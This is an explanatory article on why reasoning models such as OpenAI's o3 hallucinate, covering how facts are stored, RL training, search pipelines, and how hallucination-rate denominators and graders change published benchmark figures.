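# Hallucination Rates in Reasoning Models and What Web Search Does to Them

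## Reasoning models, hallucination and web search

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, sometimes present false statements as fact, which researchers call hallucination. In April 2025 OpenAI released o3, a more capable successor to its model o1, and found that o3 gave false answers about people roughly twice as often as o1. In the accompanying technical report, OpenAI (2025) noted that o3 made more claims overall, both true and false, and called for more research into the cause.

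o3 is a reasoning model: before it answers, it writes a long intermediate text, the chain of thought, in which it works towards the answer. It can also search the web while it does so. Both features affect how often a model is wrong, but neither is where its facts come from in the first place.

### How a model stores facts

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they train the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the actual next word slightly more probable. The model picks up facts through these adjustments; developers don't enter them separately. If "Michael Jordan" and "basketball" often appear together, the adjustments produce weights that connect the two.

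Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, describes an idealised case in which a model completes the phrase "Michael Jordan plays". The model holds a long list of numbers for each word, and certain patterns in those numbers, called features, represent properties. One component copies the *Michael* feature to the position of the word "Jordan", and another merges the two into a single *Michael Jordan* feature. Weights attached to that feature then activate others, such as *plays basketball* and *Chicago Bulls player*, and a further component carries these to the end of the phrase, where the model produces "basketball". In the simplest case, a single weight stores the whole association. Beckmann points out that an incorrect association learned in training would work in the same way.

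Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked how such links form. They took partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, and added passages about fictional subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, to the training text. After every training step, they measured the probability that the model gave to the right words. The probability jumped after each encounter with a passage, then fell as training moved on to other text, quickly at first and more slowly later. If a fact appears often enough, the gains accumulate until the model can produce it. If the interval between encounters is too long, each gain disappears before the next encounter, and further training on the same text does not help. Chang and colleagues call the longest interval that still allows learning the learnability threshold. They offer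 it as a hypothesis about ordinary pretraining, where the threshold probably differs between types of fact.

A few facts appear on millions of pages, but most appear on hardly any. Researchers call these rare facts the "long tail". *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) showed that a model's accuracy on a question depends on how many training documents are relevant to it.

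Rare material also competes with common material for room. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied the competition in small networks trained on a mixture of artificial tasks, where they could prove which features a network of a given size should end up with. Each feature has a utility

u = π × λ

where π is how often its task occurs and λ is how much of the task the feature accounts for. A network with room for N features keeps the N with the highest utility, so a rare task gets a place only if the network is large. Size helps in another way too. Once a large network has learned the common tasks well, they cause only weak adjustments to its weights, and whatever it picked up from a rare task survives until the next encounter. In a small network the common tasks go on causing strong adjustments, which overwrite it. Huang and colleagues saw the same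 pattern in language models of up to four billion weights. Their tasks were artificial, though, so the step from there to people's biographies is an inference.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, deal with facts directly and treat recall as a signal that has to rise above noise. A model must represent more facts than it has independent directions to put them in. The directions therefore overlap, and recalling one fact stirs up a little of many others. Let f be how often a fact occurs in the training text and N the number of directions available. The model recalls the fact, roughly, when

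s(f) > 1/√N

where s(f) is the strength of the stored fact and grows with f. More mentions raise the left side, and a bigger model lowers the right: four times as many directions halve the noise. Smith and colleagues are careful to call this an account that fits their data, since other accounts might fit it too.

A poorly stored fact can produce a wrong answer instead of none, partly because pretraining favours probable text. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) observes that for a rare fact, a generic continuation is often more probable than the true one. For example, "peasant" is a good guess for the occupation of someone born in eighteenth-century France. Birthdays are the clearest case, because no pattern connects a person to a date. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that the error rate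 on such facts after pretraining should be at least the share of them that appeared exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appeared exactly once, a model should get at least a fifth of birthday questions wrong.

They also give an example in which the open model DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Kalai's own birthday and told to reply only if it knew. On three tries it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Each reply was an attempted answer, meaning one that commits to something specific, although the instruction allowed an abstention, such as "I don't know".

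A model's training data contains nothing about events that happened after the developers collected it, so the model may give an outdated answer.

### What reasoning training adds

Pretraining produces a model that continues text, and post-training then turns it into an assistant. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual post-training recipe for reasoning models as fine-tuning on worked examples followed by reinforcement learning. In this second step, the model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely.

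OpenAI describes o3's training only in outline, as large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI gave a much fuller account of its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A template tells the model to write its reasoning first, between two markers, and then its final answer. For each problem the model writes sixteen attempts. In mathematics an attempt earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not; for code, the score depends on whether the program passes a set of tests. The procedure then compares each attempt with its fifteen siblings:

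A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r is the attempt's reward. Suppose four of the sixteen attempts succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. A separate reward for keeping to the template changes these scores slightly. Training raises the probability of the text in the successful attempts, including the chain of thought, and lowers that of the rest. Over thousands of training steps, DeepSeek's chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens, or word fragments, to thousands, and a growing share of the text was devoted to checking results and trying other approaches.

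A reward that a program can compute in this way is called a verifiable reward, and requiring one limits what the model can practise on. DeepSeek used 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 coding problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to check automatically. A further 66,000 general prompts included factual question answering, but for those, other models rated the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents the training of a later open model, extends verifiable rewards to more general domains. Its mathematics and code checkers work much like DeepSeek's, with algebra software to recognise equivalent answers.

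The mathematics checker evaluates only the final answer, so a false statement halfway through goes unpenalized if the last line is right. DeepSeek chose this design because it thought fixed patterns of human reasoning might hold the model back. Training on some tens of thousands of problems, most of them in mathematics, code and science, cannot add much to what a model has stored about people, places or opening hours. For those facts, it still depends on pretraining or search.

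### Two kinds of hallucination

So far, "hallucination" has meant a false statement about the world. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the term this way, for cases where a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true". When a model works from documents, it can also make statements that the source it relies on doesn't support. Kalai and colleagues draw a related distinction between extrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the training data or reality, and intrinsic ones, which contradict the user's prompt. An example of the intrinsic kind is that several models miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", even though the word was in the question. Lack of support is a broader category than contradiction because it includes statements about things the source doesn't mention.

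Factual errors and unsupported answers can occur separately. Suppose a public pool closed at eight every day until September, when its Sunday closing time moved to six, and a user now asks when it closes this Sunday. A model that answers "eight" from an old listings page is wrong but faithful to its source. If it answers "six" but cites a page that gives only the pool's address, the answer is correct but unsupported. Someone who checks answers against the cited page would pass the first and fail the second, while someone who calls the pool would do the reverse, so error rates from the two kinds of check are not interchangeable.

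Grounding, or basing an answer on retrieved or supplied text, is the standard remedy for gaps in a model's stored facts, but the quality of that text limits how accurate the answer can be.

### A search-enabled answer, step by step

A closed-book model answers from its training alone. The simplest way to give it outside sources is retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches passages once, before the model starts to write. In newer systems, the results so far determine the next step. *Reasoning–Search–Augmented LLMs* (Poudel, Chapagain and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of planning, querying, retrieving, integrating, verifying and stopping, and notes that a single model may perform these functions with no visible boundary between them. o3 works this way and can call a search tool in the middle of its chain of thought. A residual error is a mistake that remains when a model has search,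 and one could occur at any step in answering the Eastmere question.

**Deciding to search.** The model's next output is either a search request or the start of an answer. If old pages about the pool were common enough in the training text, the model may give "eight o'clock" a high probability and answer without searching. The user then gets an outdated answer, even though the system could have looked it up.

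A search query can seem reasonable and still miss the right page. "Eastmere pool hours", for example, omits the word "Sunday" and might return results for a billiards hall. If the right page is not among the results, the model has to try another query, however carefully it reads the pages it found.

The search engine returns a list of titles, each with a snippet, a short extract from the page. In the experiments in *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), the list has ten entries, and the model has separate tools for searching, opening a page and finding text. The model can go wrong at this stage by choosing a poor source. For example, a listings site with outdated opening hours may rank first and the town council's own page fourth.

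A model can answer from a search snippet without opening the page. The snippet from a council's page might read "Open daily until 8 pm" and cut off before "except Sundays", so an answer based on it would be wrong even though the page is the best source in the results. Opening the page usually fixes this, unless the tool supplies an old copy. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) raises the possibility that OpenAI's search service does this, answering from a copy it already holds and using the new fetch only to update that copy for the next question.

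A model can extract the wrong fact from a page that contains the right one. It may wrongly take a figure from the Saturday row of a table of hours. Or the page may plainly give six, but the model answers eight because its weights favour eight. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) deals with this conflict between memorised facts and text in the prompt. Training a model always to follow the text would create another problem, because the model would then also follow false text that someone had planted in the prompt.

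The model can also check further at this point. If the listings site gives eight and the council gives six, a second search or a look at the dates on the two pages would probably resolve the conflict. A model that stops at the first plausible figure does not detect the conflict at all.

**Writing the answer.** Suppose the model has the right time and writes that the pool closes at six on Sundays, with last entry half an hour earlier. Many pools have such a rule, but the council's page doesn't mention one. The claim about last entry is therefore a hallucination of the unsupported kind, even if it is true.

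Finally, the model attaches citations that link its statements to web pages. A citation is fabricated if the page does not exist, and unfaithful if the page exists but contradicts the statement or does not support it. For example, the link for a closing time of "six o'clock" might lead to the council's page on swimming lessons, which gives no closing time. Users can detect a fabricated citation by clicking the link, but they have to read the page to detect an unfaithful one.

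## The o3 result and how a hallucination rate is calculated

The figures for o3 come from a system card, the test report that OpenAI publishes with a new model. It is dated 16 April 2025, though the web copy on OpenAI's site is misdated 1 March 2024. In the system card, OpenAI compared o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, with o1 on two sets of factual questions.

| Test | Model | Correct | Hallucinated |
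|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% |
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% |

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) explains how OpenAI built the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, which is public. Human annotators wrote questions with a single short answer that should never change, such as the name of the woman the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985. A second annotator answered each question independently, and OpenAI dropped the question if the two answers disagreed. To make sure the questions were hard, annotators tried each one on four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept it only if at least one reply was wrong. Because the questions were selected for difficulty, o3's 51% error rate on them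 doesn't show how often it errs in ordinary use.

PersonQA is an internal OpenAI test. OpenAI describes it in one sentence, as a set of questions and publicly available facts about people. OpenAI did not say in the April card whether the models could search the web during either test. The models probably couldn't, because Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of the SimpleQA answers, and a model with a browser should get far more than half of them right.

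OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do badly on PersonQA because smaller models know less about the world. For o3, it noted only that the model makes more claims, an effect it called minor on SimpleQA and more pronounced on PersonQA.

OpenAI's card first reported only the PersonQA results. The SimpleQA rows, which show a much smaller gap, were not yet in the text when the software developer Simon Willison quoted it on 21 April. Willison could find no further details about PersonQA and doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines.

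TechCrunch was the first to report o3's hallucination figures, according to Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors*. Other outlets emphasized OpenAI's uncertainty about the cause, as in BGR's *ChatGPT o3 Hallucinates More Than o1, And OpenAI Has No Idea Why*. In May, the New York Times concluded more broadly that errors were rising with the new reasoning systems. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Sources* (2025) repeats that conclusion.

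Some of the coverage wrongly compared the new models with older ones. OECD's *OpenAI's New ChatGPT Models Show Elevated Hallucination Risks* (2025), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, includes a South Korean headline that put the new models' hallucination rate at an all-time high. But in its February card for GPT-4.5, OpenAI (2025) had reported a PersonQA hallucination rate of 52% for the older GPT-4o, worse than o3 or o4-mini. Techzine cited the same card but gave GPT-4o's rate as 30%, which made o3 look slightly worse than GPT-4o when it had done clearly better.

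### Three ratios

Suppose a model answers a share C of the questions correctly and a share W wrongly, and abstains on the rest, N, so that C + W + N = 1. "Hallucination rate" can then mean any of these:

- wrong answers over all questions: W
- wrong answers over attempted answers: W / (C + W)
- wrong answers over all answers that were not correct: W / (W + N)

The ratio over all questions is the chance of getting a false answer to a question from the test, which is useful to someone about to ask one. Someone who already has an answer would want the ratio over attempted answers, whose complement Wei and colleagues report as "correct given attempted". The ratio over answers that were not correct covers only the questions the model didn't get right, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. The AA-Omniscience benchmark uses this last ratio.

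OpenAI's system card gives an accuracy and a hallucination rate for each model, but no abstention rate. On PersonQA, the two figures add up to 63% for o1 and 92% for o3. If the remainder is abstention, o1 abstained on about 37% of the questions and o3 on about 8%.

That reading is an inference from the figures, and OpenAI's wording makes it less certain. The card describes both tests as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, which could mean that 16% and 33% are already shares of attempts. In that case, o1 would have answered about 56% of the questions and got 9% of the total wrong, while o3 would have answered 88% and got 29% of the total wrong, a wider gap than the headlines reported.

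Based on later documents, OpenAI seems to have calculated the hallucination rate by dividing wrong answers by all questions, including those the model didn't answer. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two open models, uses the same two measures and defines the hallucination rate as whether the model answered the question incorrectly. Kalai and colleagues report that o4-mini got 24% of SimpleQA questions right, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The right and wrong shares are within a percentage point of the accuracy and hallucination rate that the gpt-oss card gives for o4-mini.

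On that basis, the PersonQA results come out as follows.

| Model | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempted answers | Wrong, of answers not correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 16% | 25% | 30% |
| o3 | 33% | 36% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 48% | 57% | 75% |

o3's hallucination rate is twice o1's as a share of all questions, 1.4 times as a share of attempted answers, and 2.7 times as a share of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. The ranking also depends on the denominator. o4-mini has the highest rate on the first two measures, but o3 has the highest on the third because it rarely abstained when it lacked the right answer.

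A hallucination rate calculated over all questions means little without the accuracy beside it, because a model that never answered would have a rate of zero. In January 2025 OpenAI (2025) reported that o3-mini, a small reasoning model, got 21.7% of PersonQA right and 14.8% wrong. A month later GPT-4.5, then OpenAI's largest model, got 78% right and 19% wrong. By OpenAI's published measure, o3-mini hallucinated less, but it had apparently abstained on nearly two thirds of the questions. When it did answer, it was wrong about 41% of the time, against 20% for GPT-4.5. Some tests combine accuracy and hallucination rate into one score by deducting points for wrong answers.

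o3 makes more claims than o1, as OpenAI noted, but this accounts for only part of the rise in wrong answers. o3 attempted about 92% of PersonQA questions and o1 about 63%. The net increase of 29 points consisted of 12 points of correct answers and 17 of wrong ones. If o3 had been wrong in 25% of its attempts, as o1 was, it would have got about 23% of the questions wrong, not 33%.

The other ten points may just reflect the difficulty of the questions o1 skipped, which were presumably those it was least likely to get right. o3 did answer more questions correctly in total. Without results for individual questions, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether o3 also missed questions that o1 had got right.

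On SimpleQA, o1 abstained on only about 9% of questions and o3 on almost none. Their error rates on the questions they attempted were close, at 48% for o1 and 51% for o3.

### Long answers

These ratios apply to questions with one short answer. A biography might contain thirty statements, twenty-eight of them true, and marking the whole text right or wrong would not show how many are true. For long answers, researchers therefore use a claim-level rate. They split the text into separate factual claims, usually with a language model, check each claim against some source, and divide the number that fail by the total.

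FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this with biographies and checks the claims against Wikipedia. Half of LongFact asks for long answers about concepts, and the other half asks about particular people, places and other objects. Its developers check the claims with web searches. Both tests have fairly few prompts, but each prompt yields many claims. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) lists 500 prompts for FActScore and 1,140 for each half of LongFact.

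Suppose a model writes that a chemist was born in Leeds in 1901 and later won a medal, and only the year is wrong. The sentence contains three claims (the birthplace, the year and the medal), so the claim-level rate is one in three. A strict grader of whole answers would mark the sentence as a hallucination. A SimpleQA grader might pass it if the question was where the chemist was born, because "Leeds" matches the reference answer and nothing in the reference contradicts the year.

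A low claim-level rate can still mean that most long answers contain an error. If each claim is false with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that an answer with n claims contains at least one false claim is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*, quoting a report in *Nature*, gives o3's hallucination rate on LongFact without web access as 7.9% of claims. If errors were independent, an answer with ten claims would contain at least one error 56% of the time, and one with twenty claims 81% of the time. But errors tend to cluster, because a model that confuses two people will get several facts wrong at once. The true shares are therefore probably lower, though they still rise with the length of the answer.

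Adding safe statements to an answer can also lower its hallucination rate. If a biography has twenty claims and two are false, the rate is 10%. Add twenty safe statements (the chemist was a scientist, Leeds is in England) and the rate falls to 5%, though the same two false claims remain. So o3's rates of 7.9% on LongFact, 33% on PersonQA and 51% on SimpleQA, all presumably without search, do not contradict one another, because they have different denominators and the questions differ in difficulty.

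### Answer keys and graders

Two tests that use the same ratio can still give different results because of mistakes in the tests. Wei and colleagues had a third annotator answer 1,000 SimpleQA questions and examined every mismatch with the reference answers. Some mismatches were annotator or grader errors, but 2.8% of the questions were defective. One asked for the distance between two cities without specifying whether by road or by air. Another asked for the date Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve, on which reputable sources differ. From this they estimated the benchmark's error rate at about 3%, so a flawless model would appear to hallucinate on about that share of the questions.

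Faulty questions matter little when comparing o3 with o1, since both were tested on the same ones. They matter more for very accurate models, whose remaining "errors" may largely be mistakes in the answer key.

Defects are probably also more common among the hardest questions, because a question with a wrong answer key looks hard whichever model is tested. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) saw signs of this at Google when they cut SimpleQA down to 1,000 cleaner questions for *SimpleQA Verified*. They first removed near-duplicates (119 questions asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded) and repeatedly favoured questions that leading models got wrong. Of the 1,218 remaining questions, they discarded 145, or 12%, because the question was ambiguous or the sources did not agree on a single answer.

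Then they replaced exact numerical answers with acceptable ranges. On the same 1,073 questions, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 56.5 to 58.4. (The score is an average of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over attempted ones.)

Nearly all these tests use a language model to grade replies. For SimpleQA, a ChatGPT model compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with only two grades, though they did not study the grader formally. To look for problems with the grader, Haas and colleagues had it mark the same replies ten times, with settings that made its output more random, and read the replies whose marks varied most.

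One reply said that the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify 180 stars an hour, but the figure in the answer key is 200. Other replies were soft refusals. When asked how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department, a model replied that the show gives no exact number but that he had been there a long time. The grader could count that reply as an abstention, which adds to N, or as wrong, which adds to W. For a model that hedges often, this decision can change all three ratios.

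The grader's instructions can have a far larger effect. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had people label 900 answers from three small open models, then had seven language models judge the same answers. They instructed the judges in one prompt to flag anything the reference answer did not support, and in another to flag only contradictions and false specific claims, as the human annotators had done.

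With the support-based prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 flagged 36 to 48 percentage points more answers than the humans did. The humans found hallucinations in 51% of answers from Mistral-7B, one of the three models, while GPT-5.4 found them in 99%. With the prompt about factual correctness, GPT-5.4's rates were within 8 points of the human rates. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 stayed within 7 points of the human rates under either prompt, so weak judges alone do not explain the problem.

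Judges wrongly flag good answers mostly because SimpleQA-style references are only a few words long and models often elaborate. A judge that looks for support in the reference will flag a correct answer if it adds a true detail that the reference does not mention. When Valjakka and colleagues removed the elaborations, the share of good answers that the judge wrongly flagged fell from 53% to 23%. Splitting an answer into claims does not avoid the problem, since the judge still needs a rule for claims that its source does not mention.

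### Private questions and repeated runs

OpenAI published SimpleQA's answer key and grader, so outsiders can inspect them. They cannot inspect PersonQA's, and because they don't know how many questions it has, they cannot calculate the margin of error on o3's 33% hallucination rate. Tests are kept private because questions and answers posted on the web can end up in the training text of later models, which may then recall the answers from the test itself. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a compromise in which half of the 2,104 questions in its test of memorised facts are public and half are private.

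The same model can get different results on the same test. Wizwand's aggregator page *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web* lists o3 at 54% correct and 46% wrong, while the April card lists 49% and 51%. The newer figures seem to come from OpenAI's GPT-5 card of August 2025, since the page's entries for two other models match figures that Kalai and colleagues take from that card. With 4,326 questions, sampling error is only about 1.5 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain a five-point difference. OpenAI may have changed the model, its settings or the grader.

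o4-mini changed more, and less evenly. Between April and August its accuracy on PersonQA stayed at 36%, but its hallucination rate fell from 48% to 36%. If the remainder is abstention, it had gone from abstaining on 16% of the questions to abstaining on 28%.

o1's figures had moved too, which bears directly on the headline result. In the February card OpenAI gave o1 55% correct and 20% wrong on PersonQA; in April it gave 47% and 16%. OpenAI warned in the April card that it had tested the latest versions of its live models and that their values might differ slightly from those at launch. Over attempted answers o1 barely changed, at 27% and then 25%, so most of the drop in its published rate came from attempting fewer questions. Measured against the February figure, o3 hallucinated about 1.7 times as often as o1, not twice.

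## Whether reasoning training raises hallucination in general

Comparing o3 with o1 cannot settle whether reasoning training makes models hallucinate more, because OpenAI trained both to reason. A direct test needs one model with the training and a closely related one without it. Two groups of researchers compared such pairs in 2025, mostly from open models, and reached opposite conclusions about DeepSeek-R1.

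Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, tested R1 and DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from the same company, on SimpleQA without search. R1 got 28.5% right and V3 got 23.8%. On TriviaQA, an older and easier set of quiz questions, R1 got 79.0% and V3 got 76.8%. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, gave the same models three other tests, and R1 hallucinated more than V3 on all three.

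### Why the DeepSeek results differ

SimpleQA and TriviaQA test recall of particular facts. TruthfulQA, one of Li and Ng's three tests, contains questions that have a popular wrong answer, such as what happens to people who eat watermelon seeds, and a second language model judges whether each reply is truthful. HalluQA works in much the same way. In the part of HaluEval that Li and Ng used, the model has to pick the correct answer to a question from two candidates. This tests judgment more than recall, since the correct answer is already in the prompt. A model could get better at recalling an obscure date and also get worse at keeping an answer that was correct at first.

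Li and Ng found some evidence of the second effect. They manually reviewed 200 HaluEval questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not, and traced most of R1's errors to incorrect reasoning steps. But the sample excluded questions that V3 got wrong, so it can't show how often reasoning led R1 to the right answer on those.

The scoring differs as well. Yao and colleagues count only correct answers, so an abstention scores the same as a false answer. Li and Ng count untruthful replies, and under TruthfulQA's usual rules "I have no comment" is truthful. R1 could therefore do better than V3 on the first measure and worse on the second just by answering more often. On SimpleQA, R1's share of correct answers was 4.7 points higher than V3's. If its abstention rate was 10 points lower, for example, its share of wrong answers was 5.3 points higher, and R1 was both more accurate and more prone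 to hallucinate, as o3 was on PersonQA. Without abstention rates for the two models, this is only a possibility, and it can't explain the HaluEval result, where the model has to choose an answer.

The two groups agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Li and Ng blame reinforcement learning, but in four of their six pairs the reasoning model was not trained with it. DeepSeek made those four models by distillation, training smaller Qwen and Llama models to imitate text written by R1. Yao and colleagues also find that distilled models tend to do worse. Only Li and Ng's other two pairs, with R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, provide evidence about reinforcement learning itself.

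### Three training recipes

Yao and colleagues sorted twelve reasoning models by how their developers trained them. Developers usually start with a round of worked examples, known as a cold start, and then use reinforcement learning. Some skip the worked examples and use only reinforcement learning, while others use only distillation.

The 17,944 TriviaQA questions normally come with a Wikipedia excerpt, which the researchers withheld so that the models had to rely on memory. A language model, Qwen3-32B, graded the replies because exact matching would have rejected too many correct answers. For example, the answer key for a question about a country divided by the Malaysian town of Limbang reads "Abode of Peace", another name for Brunei, so the reply "Brunei" would not have matched.

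The table gives the share of correct answers, first for the comparison model and then for the reasoning model.

| Recipe | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Full | Qwen3-32B | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| Full | GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| Full | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
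| Reinforcement learning only | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Distillation only | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| Distillation only | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| Distillation only | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Distillation only | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
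| Distillation only | Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

All four models with the full recipe beat their comparison models on both tests. Some of the SimpleQA gains, such as GLM-4-Z1-32B's 0.6 points, are small enough to be chance, but the TriviaQA gains come from four times as many questions and are too large for that. The other two recipes mostly lowered accuracy. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero lost two thirds of its correct TriviaQA answers. The five distilled models lost less, and two improved slightly on TriviaQA, but all five averaged lower across the two tests.

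Several of the comparisons in the table are looser than they look. The Qwen3-32B row compares a single model with its reasoning switched off and on, so it measures the effect of a chain of thought rather than of reasoning training. The R1 row compares R1 with V3, but DeepSeek trained R1 from V3-Base, which Yao and colleagues found too expensive to run.

Most of the remaining comparison models are also base models, with no training as assistants. Yao and colleagues gave them three sample questions with answers so that they would reply in the right format. After three answered examples, a base model will probably answer the fourth question too, while a model with more training might respond "I don't know." Part of the fall in accuracy could therefore be abstention rather than hallucination.

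The recipe may not explain why some models did better than others, either. Companies use the full recipe for their flagship models, while models trained by reinforcement learning alone are mostly research projects or intermediate steps in building other models. DeepSeek's training for R1 also included general prompts, some of them factual questions. Yao and colleagues trained none of the twelve models, and they acknowledge that a stricter study would have to hold the training data and the number of training steps constant.

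### How the less accurate models fail

To find out what was going wrong, Yao and colleagues had Qwen3-32B check the wrong answers of one model from each group for two patterns. In the first, which they call repetition, the model keeps restating the same idea in slightly different words, sometimes until it reaches its length limit. When asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* had said about fear, DeepMath-Zero kept producing variations on "Life is a game of fear" and never gave an answer.

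The second pattern is a mismatch between the chain of thought and the answer. A distilled model's chain of thought about who founded the Red Hot Peppers, a jazz band, settled tentatively on Freddie Keppard, but its answer was "Fred Hager". Yao and colleagues list Keppard as the correct answer, but the band was Jelly Roll Morton's, so both the chain of thought and the answer were wrong.

| Model examined | Repetition, SimpleQA | Mismatch, SimpleQA | Repetition, TriviaQA | Mismatch, TriviaQA |
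|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B (full recipe) | 5.6% | 1.0% | 5.8% | 1.0% |
| DeepMath-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | 17.8% | 4.6% | 14.7% | 4.3% |
| Distilled Qwen model | 9.7% | 1.0% | 17.9% | 1.7% |

These percentages are shares of each model's wrong answers, and even in the worst case more than three quarters of the wrong answers show neither pattern. DeepMath-Zero missed 65.6% of the TriviaQA questions. If 14.7% of those misses involved repetition and 4.3% a mismatch, the two patterns affected at most about 12% of all questions, while the model's accuracy had fallen by 20 points. The patterns can therefore explain perhaps half of the fall, but only on the generous assumption that the model would otherwise have got all of those questions right. A reply that loops forever also lowers accuracy without being a hallucination in the usual sense, because it contains no false answer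 for a user to believe.

The less accurate models probably still held the facts but had become worse at producing them. Yao and colleagues measured how far training had moved the average weight in each model. The change was largest in GLM-4-Z1-32B, whose accuracy improved, and nearly 300 times smaller in DeepMath-Zero. A change that small is unlikely to have overwritten more than a third of the trivia that the base model could recall.

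Calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right, also changed. The researchers asked each TriviaQA question ten times and took the most common answer. If seven of the ten replies agreed, the model's confidence was 0.7, and a well-calibrated model should be right on about 70% of such questions. The expected calibration error sums up the mismatch. It sorts the answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

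ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and n the total. Zero is perfect. The error fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B. It rose from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero, from 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B, and from 0.112 to 0.127 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The last of these hardly counts as damage, since the distilled model still ended up better calibrated than the base model from which GLM-4-Z1-32B started.

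Yao and colleagues go further and argue that the models trained by reinforcement learning or distillation alone have partly lost their internal representation of uncertainty. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer would be right. The published results can't support the argument. Nine of the ten probe scores match the TriviaQA accuracies in the earlier table to the decimal, probably because someone copied the wrong column. The score for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, for example, is 15.5%, but a probe that predicted "wrong" every time would have scored 84.5% on that model.

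### OpenAI's models with and without reasoning

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives accuracy and hallucination rates on SimpleQA, without web access, for its reasoning and non-reasoning models. The last column below is what remains after subtracting both rates from 100%.

| Model | Reasoning | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 44% | 52% | 4% |
| o3 | yes | 54% | 46% | 0% |
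| gpt-5-main | no | 46% | 47% | 7% |
| gpt-5-thinking | yes | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| o4-mini | yes | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | yes | 22% | 26% | 52% |

In both generations, the large reasoning model got more questions right and fewer wrong than its non-reasoning counterpart. This is evidence against a general rule that reasoning training raises hallucination, but OpenAI doesn't disclose the sizes of these models, and a larger model would store more facts with or without reasoning.

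The two small models make the more useful comparison because both reason and have similarly limited knowledge. The newer one gave about a third as many wrong answers because it abstained on half the questions. When it did answer, it was right 46% of the time, against 24% for o4-mini. OpenAI also found that in long answers, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, with or without web access.

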